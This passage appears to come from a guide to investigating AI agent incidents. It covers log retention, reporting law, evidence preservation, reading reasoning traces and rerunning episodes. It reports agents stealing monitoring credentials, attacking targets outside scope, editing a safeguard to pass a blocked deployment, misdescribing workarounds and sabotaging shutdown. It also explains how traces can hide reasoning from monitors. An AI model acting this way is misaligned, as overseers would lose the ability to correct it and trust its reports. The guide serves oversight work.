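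Ezell and colleagues don't think that all of this belongs in an incident report. The report itself should have the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools, and activity logs with personal information removed. Developers and deployers should keep the rest and give it to investigators on request:

- complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers
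- change logs for the model and scaffolding, which might reveal that the trouble began with an update
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart
- any errors the tools returned, and how the agent got access to them

Tool records are easy to overlook, but investigators often need them to tell a bad decision from bad information. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's order history but sometimes hits a request limit and gives generic advice instead. If the log contains only the advice and not the request limit, the agent looks incompetent.

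The framework's categories don't cleanly separate confusion from goal pursuit. Cognitive errors include overlooking crucial information, which is confusion, and manipulating a user into buying a product, which may be goal pursuit. Misreading the signature rule and preferring a full warehouse could both count as cognitive errors. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding what to save than for making the diagnosis.

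### How long the providers keep it

Many default retention periods are around 30 days. The table lists the main ones from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. These periods apply to businesses that use the models through an API, an interface that lets software access them.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for detecting abuse, or standard retention | Up to 30 days | 30 days for its most capable models |
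| Saved responses | At least 30 days on the Responses API, unless the customer turns storage off | 29 days for batch jobs |
| Transcripts or state of agents the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Files in a temporary container | Until the container expires | Up to 30 days |
| Content that safety systems flag | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

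OpenAI says its abuse logs contain prompts, responses and data such as classifier results. It doesn't mention raw reasoning, so a customer would have to ask whether the logs include it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company retains conversations by default only for its most capable models, but a settings menu on the same page lists 30 days as "standard", so the hospital's contract is a safer guide to what is kept and for how long.

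Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't normally store prompts or responses after answering. On OpenAI's API, such an agreement overrides any request to save a response, so an operator who discovers a problem can't save the next exchange by adding a "store" instruction. She would have to change the setting for the whole project or save the exchange herself. Even under such an agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which might show that something looked wrong at a particular time but not what the agent had been reasoning about.

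Whom to ask for logs also depends on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic manages the data for customers who use its service directly, but AWS manages it for those who use Amazon Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AWS also requires the customer to accept a setting called provider data sharing, so a hospital using either model through Bedrock should contact both companies.

An organisation that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can keep the weights, the raw reasoning and even selected activations without asking anyone for access. But no outside provider keeps logs for it, so if its engineers never turned on text logging, there may be no transcript.

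It's unclear how often organisations keep reasoning traces, because no published survey seems to measure this. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provide detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and another 6 provide summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. But these figures, which come mostly from public documentation, describe what a user can see. A developer might discard reasoning that the agent displayed, or store hidden reasoning for years.

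### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that put a system on the market.

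*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the duties may not apply to the hospital's agent. The high-risk list includes systems that prioritise emergency patients, but it doesn't obviously include purchasing.

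Article 12 does not mention reasoning, so a company that logged only inputs and actions could probably defend that choice. For remote biometric identification, the article's minimum list consists of the times of use, the reference database, the matching input and the people who checked the result. One could still argue that a trace in which an agent plans to skip a safeguard is an event relevant to identifying risk. The six-month rule wouldn't help the hospital get the raw trace, because a trace on the developer's servers isn't under the hospital's control.

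According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears would presumably break this rule.

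This reporting duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in *Article 73*. However, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk as well as the rules on logs, so it is unclear how many systems the duty can reach before December 2027.

The Act's separate reporting duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models might not have covered the July attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

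Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a general requirement to keep agents' transcripts, but both set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Under SB 53, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring or controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so whether an incident is reportable can depend on the diagnosis of the model's intent.

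The EU's 15-day reporting deadline can fall after a 30-day log retention period has ended, because retention runs from the moment the agent makes a request and the deadline runs from the moment a company becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital notices on day 20 that its agent has been misplacing orders, the report is due by day 35, but the developer may have deleted the earliest logs on day 30. The same can happen whenever a company takes more than 15 days to notice an incident.

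The July case had delays of this length. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. Wijk and colleagues started work on 29 July, 32 days after the security alert of 27 June. Automatic deletion after 30 days would have removed the records behind both warnings before the outside investigators arrived. OpenAI has also had to preserve documents because 15 US states instructed it to after the attack.

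### The case for keeping more

Longer retention would help investigators, and there is also a security argument for it. Anthropic introduced its 30-day requirement with Claude Fable 5 because it had seen attempts at fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks, some through stolen customer accounts. It argued that detecting such misuse requires comparing activity across many requests and sessions, which is impossible if each one is deleted immediately.

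Anthropic's customers objected to this requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data this way conflicted with privacy rules, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use. After talks with more than 100 businesses, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention while it prepared a replacement. Its documentation still requires 30 days' retention for that model unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

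The privacy objection is strong for a hospital. A purchasing agent's transcript could contain patients' names from an urgent request, and an agent with access to email could collect far more. The longer the hospital stores these records, the more data a thief or careless employee could expose.

Cost is a weaker objection to keeping logs, at least for text. A million tokens take up only a few megabytes, so storage is cheap, although securing the logs and removing personal information are not. Cost is a good reason not to keep all activations, but hardly anyone proposes keeping them all.

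Developers don't show customers the raw reasoning because a competitor could train its own model on it. Trade secrecy is a reason to limit who can read the traces, but not to delete them, since a developer can keep a trace for investigators without showing it to anyone else.

Anthropic's planned replacement would put the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. OpenAI has built a similar system. This would address much of the privacy objection, and in a crisis the hospital might already hold part of the record. But Willing describes the stored data only as activity data, so a customer should ask whether it includes the raw reasoning.

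Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They would also set a longer initial period for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, and limit who qualifies for zero retention. This seems about right. Logs should be kept longer for an agent that can empty a region's stock of intravenous fluid than for a chatbot that drafts emails, and the AI Act's six months would be a reasonable minimum for the agent's transcripts, including its reasoning.

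Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants to go further and make companies publish their agents' traces. That would help outsiders check a developer's account, but it would be hard to publish traces in full while protecting patient privacy. Giving investigators confidential access would achieve most of the benefit.

### The first hour

The hospital shouldn't delay cutting off a dangerous agent to save its logs. Revoking the agent's credentials leaves most of the record intact, whereas deleting the agent may destroy the record. The order below puts the evidence that disappears soonest near the top.

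1. **Pause the agent or revoke its credentials, but don't delete it.** On hosted services, deleting a session can delete its transcript. Some products can only be stopped by withdrawing the whole deployment, so check what that removes.
2. **Copy the agent's working files.** A temporary container may expire soon after the agent stops, and its contents go with it.
3. **Export the full transcript.** Include system prompts, tool replies, error messages, request identifiers and any encrypted reasoning blocks, even though nobody at the hospital can read them.
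4. **Store the copies where the agent can't reach them.** The July agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert about them. Use a new account, and compute a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each file so that any later change is detectable.
5. **Turn off automatic deletion.** If a zero-retention agreement is in force, switch the affected project to normal retention or save every new exchange locally. Neither step recovers what the provider has already discarded.
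6. **Send a written preservation request to the developer, the cloud provider and the software firm.** Give the request identifiers and times. Ask for the raw reasoning, the classifier results and the exact model version, and ask the developer to keep that version's weights.
7. **Save the configuration before anyone repairs it.** Copy the scaffolding code, settings, permissions and standing instructions as they were during the incident.
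8. **Collect independent records from the tools.** For the hospital, these are the stock feed's own log, the supplier emails and the database entries for each cancelled transfer.
9. **Keep a log of the response.** Write down who changed what and when, in UTC, so that investigators can separate the agent's actions from the responders'.

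## Reading a reasoning trace and judging how far to trust it

If the developer hands over the purchasing agent's raw reasoning, the operator should read it early, because actions alone often don't show whether the agent made a mistake or followed a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test, whose wrong answers look the same as those of a model that can't do better. OpenAI expects a monitor to catch many highly destructive acts from the actions alone, but in subtler cases it looks to the trace to tell an honest mistake from a strategy.

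Reading is also quick on a small scale. A 10,000-token trace is roughly 7,500 words, which takes a person about half an hour to read.

### How to read one transcript

The reader of a trace first needs the system prompt, the user's request and any outside text the agent read, because a sinister purpose in the trace may have come from someone else. *D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of cases in which a person planted malicious instructions in a system prompt and the model's reasoning then followed them.

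Next, the reader finds the harmful act in the log and works backwards to the point where the agent first wrote of it as an option. The passage just before that point is usually the one that matters, because most of what follows is about carrying out the plan. From the text around that passage, the reader reconstructs four things, checking the trace against the rest of the record for each.

1. What the agent believed. Write down each factual claim that led to the act, and beside it what the tool returned. If the agent wrote that the warehouse was empty and the stock feed had returned zero, the feed is at fault. If the feed had returned 4,000 bags, the agent misread it. If the agent wrote "4,000 bags" and ordered anyway, a false belief about stock doesn't explain the order.
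2. What it was trying to achieve. Look for a choice on which the assigned goal and a rival goal disagree. Ordering extra fluid so that wards don't run out fits both goals the hospital's agent might have. Cancelling a clinic's transfer because the warehouse would drop below 90% full fits only one.
3. Whether it recognised a limit. Check first that the signature rule was still in the text the agent was processing, because software often drops older text during long tasks. Then see whether the agent mentioned the rule and what it wrote about it.
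4. What it did when something blocked or corrected it. A rejected order or a human objection is a small natural experiment. The agent might stop, ask for help, repeat the same request, or look for another route to the same end.

The answer to the fourth question is often the most reliable, because it depends far more on what the agent did than on how candidly it wrote. Tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI includes in the system card, show why a reader shouldn't stop at the third. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs that were likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of its task every time but still often attacked targets outside it. It asked the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages,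 in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

### Marks of confusion and of goal pursuit

No single feature of a trace settles the diagnosis, because each has at least one other ordinary explanation.

| What the reader finds | Points towards | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that contradict each other | Confusion | The software dropped earlier text, so the agent no longer had its own first finding |
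| A misread instruction | Confusion | The agent chose whichever reading allowed what it already meant to do |
| The same step repeated without progress | Confusion | A broken tool keeps returning the same error to a competent agent |
| The act abandoned after a correction | Confusion | The agent noticed that someone was watching and may resume later |
| One objective kept while the means change | Goal pursuit | The objective is the assigned one and the agent is being diligent |
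| A limit acknowledged and then overridden | Goal pursuit | The agent took the request as permission, or believed it was in a simulation |

How far a mark should move the reader depends on how often confused or merely overeager agents show it too. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{goal}\mid\text{mark})}{P(\text{confusion}\mid\text{mark})} = \frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{confusion})}\times\frac{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{goal})}{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{confusion})}$$

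OpenAI has published figures that roughly indicate the last term. In one test, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the job in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. If all of those runs were ordinary overeagerness, seeing this behaviour multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing an unintended goal by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, for Sol and 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for Astra. The odds rise by that much only if every agent with an unintended goal would look for a workaround.

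Some responses to a barrier are much rarer. After an automated reviewer refused an action, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by resubmitting a similar command. It exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up in 0.3% of cases. By the same calculation, resubmitting a refused command could multiply the odds of goal pursuit by up to 20, and exploiting a gap by up to about 300. The odds would rise that much only if every agent with an unintended goal reacted that way. Either response from Sol could still be stronger evidence than a workaround after an access-denied error, and an agent that exploits a gap in the approval system deserves the most suspicion. The hospital shouldn't copy these numbers, because the tests mostly involve low stakes. It would do better to ask the developer what this model normally does when something blocks it.

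Overeager behaviour is hard to classify as either confusion or goal pursuit. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its coding traffic to a combination of eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. The reasoning trace is the natural place to check whether Astra was confused or pursuing a goal. If it took the user's request as permission, it misread an instruction. If it had written in the trace that nobody had approved the exception and then made it anyway, it would have been pursuing completion above all else, a goal its developers did not intend.

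AISI's results suggest that unclear limits account for a good deal of overriding. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It also often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and they were. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks, and notes that models in earlier security incidents had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their limits. An agent that wrongly believes nothing real is at stake can do just as much harm.

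### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) gives a clear example of confusion that a reader could easily mistake for something worse. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, it worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. "AAGGH. I keep writing 48," it wrote, and later, "I think a demon has possessed me." It said it would type 48, derived 24 again, and submitted 48.

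This was the result of a clerical error, though it can look like sabotage on a quick reading because the model found the right answer, said it would give the wrong one, and then did. The answer key used in training listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for that answer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and traced the final "48" to a pattern associated with saying that number, which was already active while the model was processing the problem. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer, and its arithmetic kept conflicting with it.

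The trace shows two of the signs of confusion, contradictory beliefs and a loop. It lacks the main sign of goal pursuit, because the model never changed its methods to get 48 accepted or used the wrong answer to gain anything. If training had rewarded 48, one could call the model's preference for it a tiny unintended goal, but that would not help us predict the model's behaviour on other problems, as knowing a stable objective should.

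The emotional language was a poor guide to what had gone wrong. Anthropic found an internal feature representing panic and anxiety that was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long traces where the model expressed no distress. The company did not see such outbursts in ordinary pilot use and does not expect them to be common outside training. A purchasing agent could still have the same fault with less emotional language, calculating a sensible order and then submitting a different one.

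The trace was good evidence of the conflict but did not help explain its cause. The model wrote about demons and possessed fingers and never mentioned a memorised answer.

### What planted hints revealed

A trace is faithful to the extent that it includes the factors that produced the behaviour. Nobody can read a model's real reasoning directly, so researchers can't compare the trace with it. Instead, they usually change something and check whether the trace accounts for the effect.

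The best-known experiment comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes the method. The researchers had models answer multiple-choice questions once without help and once with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If models switched to the hinted option far more often than to any other, the hint must have influenced them. The researchers then checked whether the models mentioned the hint in their traces. Often they didn't, and instead gave what looked like an independent argument for the professor's answer.

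Unfaithful reasoning also appears without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifying it with different reasoning each time. A purchasing agent with this fault might argue that the north warehouse holds more than the south one, and an hour later argue the reverse. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

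A third kind of test alters the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a Claude model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the written steps probably weren't producing that answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a missing hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness, because the test assumes a network's computation can be written out as a neat series of steps, and when it can't, some omissions are unavoidable. This is a reasonable objection to the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the operator much. If the omitted factor is the reason for the sixfold order, she has missed it whether or not the model could have written it down.

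The hint test is also becoming less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used the planted clues much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves little for the test to measure.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues, in response to the hint experiments, that developers need only enough information in the trace to monitor a model, not a full account of every decision. METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember. A model can follow a professor's hint to pick A without that help, but some clues are harder to use. In its progress report for that summer, METR (2025) describes giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough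 for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this should happen. In a transformer, each layer works on the results of the one below. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as part of the text. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can fit must therefore pass through the written trace at some point. They call this the necessity to think out loud, and contrast it with the propensity to do so, a habit of writing things down even when the model could manage without. The habit is weaker protection because further training could remove it.

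Emmons and colleagues (2025) used the same distinction to argue when a trace can be trusted. They attributed the known failures to tasks where the model didn't need the trace, so the text could be a justification added after the model had settled on its answer. They argued that the trace became monitorable when the reasoning was necessary, and monitors in their own experiments performed almost perfectly.

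A result from October 2026 shows that this is too simple. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave hard problems to four open-weight models. One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's record. The researchers kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the trace couldn't be a justification added afterwards. Then they compared the model's answers with and without one fact about the patient. If $p_1$ is the chance of the right answer with the fact present and $p_0$ the chance with it absent, then

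$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of the right answers that the fact must have influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, for example, the fact influenced at least a fifth of its right answers. By this measure the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

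Bürger and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model may need the trace for the task but not for the factor the reader is looking for. It might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, for example, but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step. The researchers expect traces to become reliable when the model needs many consecutive steps to work through the factor, and they think Emmons and colleagues were probably testing that situation. This explanation is still a hypothesis. The models in the study include the small Qwen3-8B, and the figures may differ for the largest commercial systems.

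How much the hospital can learn from the trace depends on whether the AI would have had to work out how to pursue the suspected purpose. Splitting a huge order among nine suppliers so that no single purchase requires a signature takes planning, and a reader has a good chance of finding that planning in the trace. But a learned preference for a full warehouse could raise every estimate of demand slightly without any planning, so the trace might never mention it and would look like a cautious forecast.

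Models can also do increasingly more without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions with no written reasoning allowed. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. For the best models, this task length has doubled roughly every year for six years, and Gould and Ward's median forecasts are that it will pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra may already be ahead of these forecasts. OpenAI reports that it can do far more without reasoning than earlier models could, and refers to AISI tests suggesting about a tenfold increase in the equivalent time. If that increase applied to Gould and Ward's measure, Astra would be at around half an hour, although the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

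Deciding to skip a signature takes a person a few seconds, so if the agent's trace doesn't mention the signature rule, that is very little evidence that the rule played no part in its decision.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can use the trace to predict or detect a particular behaviour. It can be high even when faithfulness is low. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Such a trace may leave out nearly everything about how the model reached its decision and still let the reader detect the behaviour. Conversely, *Lie to Me* describes research in which models looked faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. For example, an agent might accurately describe its demand forecast, choice of supplier and delivery dates, but omit the one consideration that made it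 cancel the clinics' transfers.

Korbak and colleagues regard faithfulness tests as only a stand-in for what safety teams want to know, and they recommend measuring monitorability directly. Most faithfulness tests use simple questions and answers, and they don't separate what a model had to write from what it happened to write.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) did this with a suite of tests that the company now runs on new models. One model performs a task, and a second acts as the monitor and answers a question about it. The question might be whether a planted hint affected the answer, which theorem the model used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the reasoning, the actions or both, and the researchers compare its verdict with the known truth. They combine the share of real cases that it catches (the true positive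 rate) with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

Despite the gaps that the hint experiments exposed, reading the trace is clearly better than ignoring it. OpenAI reports that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to the actions, and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

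### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. According to the system card, Astra scored lower at most trace lengths, and generally scored lower even when the monitor could see both its reasoning and its actions.

Most of the drop comes from Astra writing shorter traces than Sol and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. In several tests the gap largely closed once OpenAI compared traces of similar length, but in others it did not. When testers added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace seemed independent of it. The hint experiments had found the same failure in much older models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly,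 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way past the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader looking for an admission would find less evidence in Astra's traces.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions about the style of its trace, such as writing only in lower case. A model that can't control its trace probably can't disguise it. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, a tester asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything but the question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. Models can mislead readers under adversarial conditions, although OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task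 forces it to write down.

OpenAI is confident enough in Astra's behaviour to release it anyway, and part of its case is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation from the models' reasoning, so a model that writes less might receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The tests that score actions are more convincing. Astra never tried to get past the automated reviewer, for instance, and it avoided the decoy systems that Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs.

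The investigators of the July attack could count motives because the agents had written so many of them down. If those agents had been as terse as Astra, the same six days of reading might have produced a much less detailed account.

### Terse, illegible and summarised traces

A missing step in a trace is more worrying than terse writing, which isn't suspicious in itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, Sol reduced a physics problem to a single line of symbols ending in the answer, which anyone with a calculator can check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the result). Any capable language model can do the scoring from a published prompt, so the check is easy to run.

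A responder can do something similar by hand. She removes the final action from the trace, gives the rest to a colleague, and asks what the agent did next. If the colleague can follow a forecast of demand but can't tell why the agent then cancelled two transfers, the trace is missing the reasoning for that decision. A good result shows only that the written reasoning could have led to the action. Astra's responses to the health questions show that a complete and readable argument can still omit the real influence.

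If the trace before an important action is empty, the responder should record the evidence as missing. If she writes "nothing suspicious in the reasoning", the next person will assume there was reasoning to read.

Traces may become harder to read. Korbak and colleagues warn that when developers reward only the final result, nothing in the training keeps the reasoning in plain English, and that penalties for length could make models skip important steps. They also worry about designs that let a model do more of its reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used one such design, the looped transformer, in Astra. It passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets the model take more steps before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow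 a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace, but it is still investigating what did.

Customers who can't see the raw trace may not have a summary either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's interface in May 2026 could return thinking in full or in summary, but omitted it by default for the Fable and Mythos models. A hospital that never changed that setting could find no readable reasoning in its logs.

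A summary of a reasoning trace can omit the sentence in which an agent dismisses a rule. It can also hide the agent's confusion, because a model writing a tidy summary is likely to leave out contradictions and loops. The summary can still give the operator a lead, such as a belief to check against the stock feed, but it can't show that the agent has no hidden purpose.

When the developer won't release the raw text, the operator can ask a narrow question about it, such as whether the agent mentioned the signature rule between 14:05 and 14:20, and in what words. The developer can check that quickly without giving a potential competitor pages of reasoning.

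### Two diagnostic errors

A reader can miss a purpose because the agent never wrote it down. The risk is greatest when the act took little thought, when the trace is short, or when the purpose slightly biases many small decisions. Readers can look for that bias in the agent's actions. If the agent overestimated demand on 30 of 32 occasions but never wrote that it preferred a full warehouse, the repeated overestimates are better evidence of its purpose than the missing statement. They don't prove an unintended goal, since a misread instruction can bias every order in the same direction. A rerun with different stock levels could help distinguish between these explanations.

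The opposite error is to infer a purpose from dramatic or role-played language. Claude's demon is the obvious case. An agent might also write like a villain because its system prompt gave it a character, or because somebody asked it to script a disaster exercise. Innocent technical work can look bad as well. OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged Sol for suspected cheating in traces that contained temporary hacks that Sol later undid, or timing tricks. Only mistakes and artificial tests of the monitor have ever triggered OpenAI's most severe category, which is for an act that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. Those results come from coding work, and the July attack is a reminder that rare events do happen. Still, the results suggest that the first alarming sentence somebody finds in a trace will probably have a harmless explanation.

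Investigators can guard against this second error by treating the sentence as a prediction. If the agent wrote that it would keep the clinics from getting their fluid, the log should show it acting to do so, preferably in a way that the assigned task didn't require. If the agent had every opportunity but took no such action, the sentence is much weaker evidence.

After an hour with the hospital's transcript, the operator might be able to write that the stock feed had returned zero, that the agent believed the warehouse was empty, and that it said it placed the order to keep patients supplied. She could add that the agent never mentioned the signature rule, though the rule was in its instructions, and that the trace for the cancelled transfers is blank. The order now looks like confusion, the skipped signature could be confusion or intent, and she has no evidence of motive for the cancellations.

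## Rerunning the episode with one condition changed

After reading the transcript, the operator still doesn't know whether the purchasing agent skipped the signature by mistake, or why it cancelled the clinics' transfers. She can test both by restarting the agent from just before each act with one thing changed. For the signature, she restates the rule unambiguously. If the agent now waits for a signature, confusion is the more likely explanation for the original act. If it instead splits the order into small purchases that need no signature, it was more likely pursuing a goal.

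She can correct a false belief in the same way. If the agent still cancels the transfers when it has accurate stock figures, the faulty feed can't be the whole reason it cancelled them.

Neither inference is certain. An agent with its own goal may still obey a clear order, and a confused agent may keep misbehaving because the change did not address what confused it.

### The procedure

1. Restore the saved state. Load the same model version, settings and text that the agent had just before the act, along with copies of its files. Connect it to imitation suppliers, or it may order the fluid all over again.
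2. Change one condition, such as the wording of the signature rule, and leave the rest alone.
3. Repeat both versions many times. Models choose their words partly by chance, so one rerun can differ from the original for no interesting reason. The unchanged version also has to misbehave again, or the restored state is missing something that mattered.
4. Compare the rates. Decide beforehand what counts as misbehaviour, then read some of the runs, because an agent that has found a new route to the same end may count as compliant.

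Suppose the operator runs each version 20 times, and the agent skips the signature in 18 runs under the original instruction and in none under the clear one. If the wording made no difference, the chance that all 18 failures would land in the original group would be about 1 in 600 million, so the wording clearly matters.

Whether the agent is now safe is another question. If it still skips the signature with probability $p$, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

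$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. An agent that failed that often on 50 large orders a day would skip about seven signatures. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs. For $n$ clean runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

The bound also applies only to the situation she restored. Every run from one saved point has the same flood, the same stock figures and the same earlier text, so 300 reruns of Tuesday's order are weak evidence about Wednesday's order. She would do better to use some of those runs on other decisions.

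### The shutdown-resistance dispute

The best-known argument over this method began with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), a paper from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

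Critics suggested that the instructions conflicted, since a model that is shut down can't finish its problems. The Palisade team therefore tried four clearer prompts. Resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite instructions to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

Later in July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested the conflict more directly. They built a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting tasks and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it learned that the next one would shut the machine down. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that next request.

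| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so the true rates for the last three could still be as high as about 0.3% in those exact conditions. In the runs where Gemini had a warning and still didn't comply, its trace always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers developed the clarified instructions on Gemini, but the instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs, which is good evidence that the wording doesn't just happen to work on one model.

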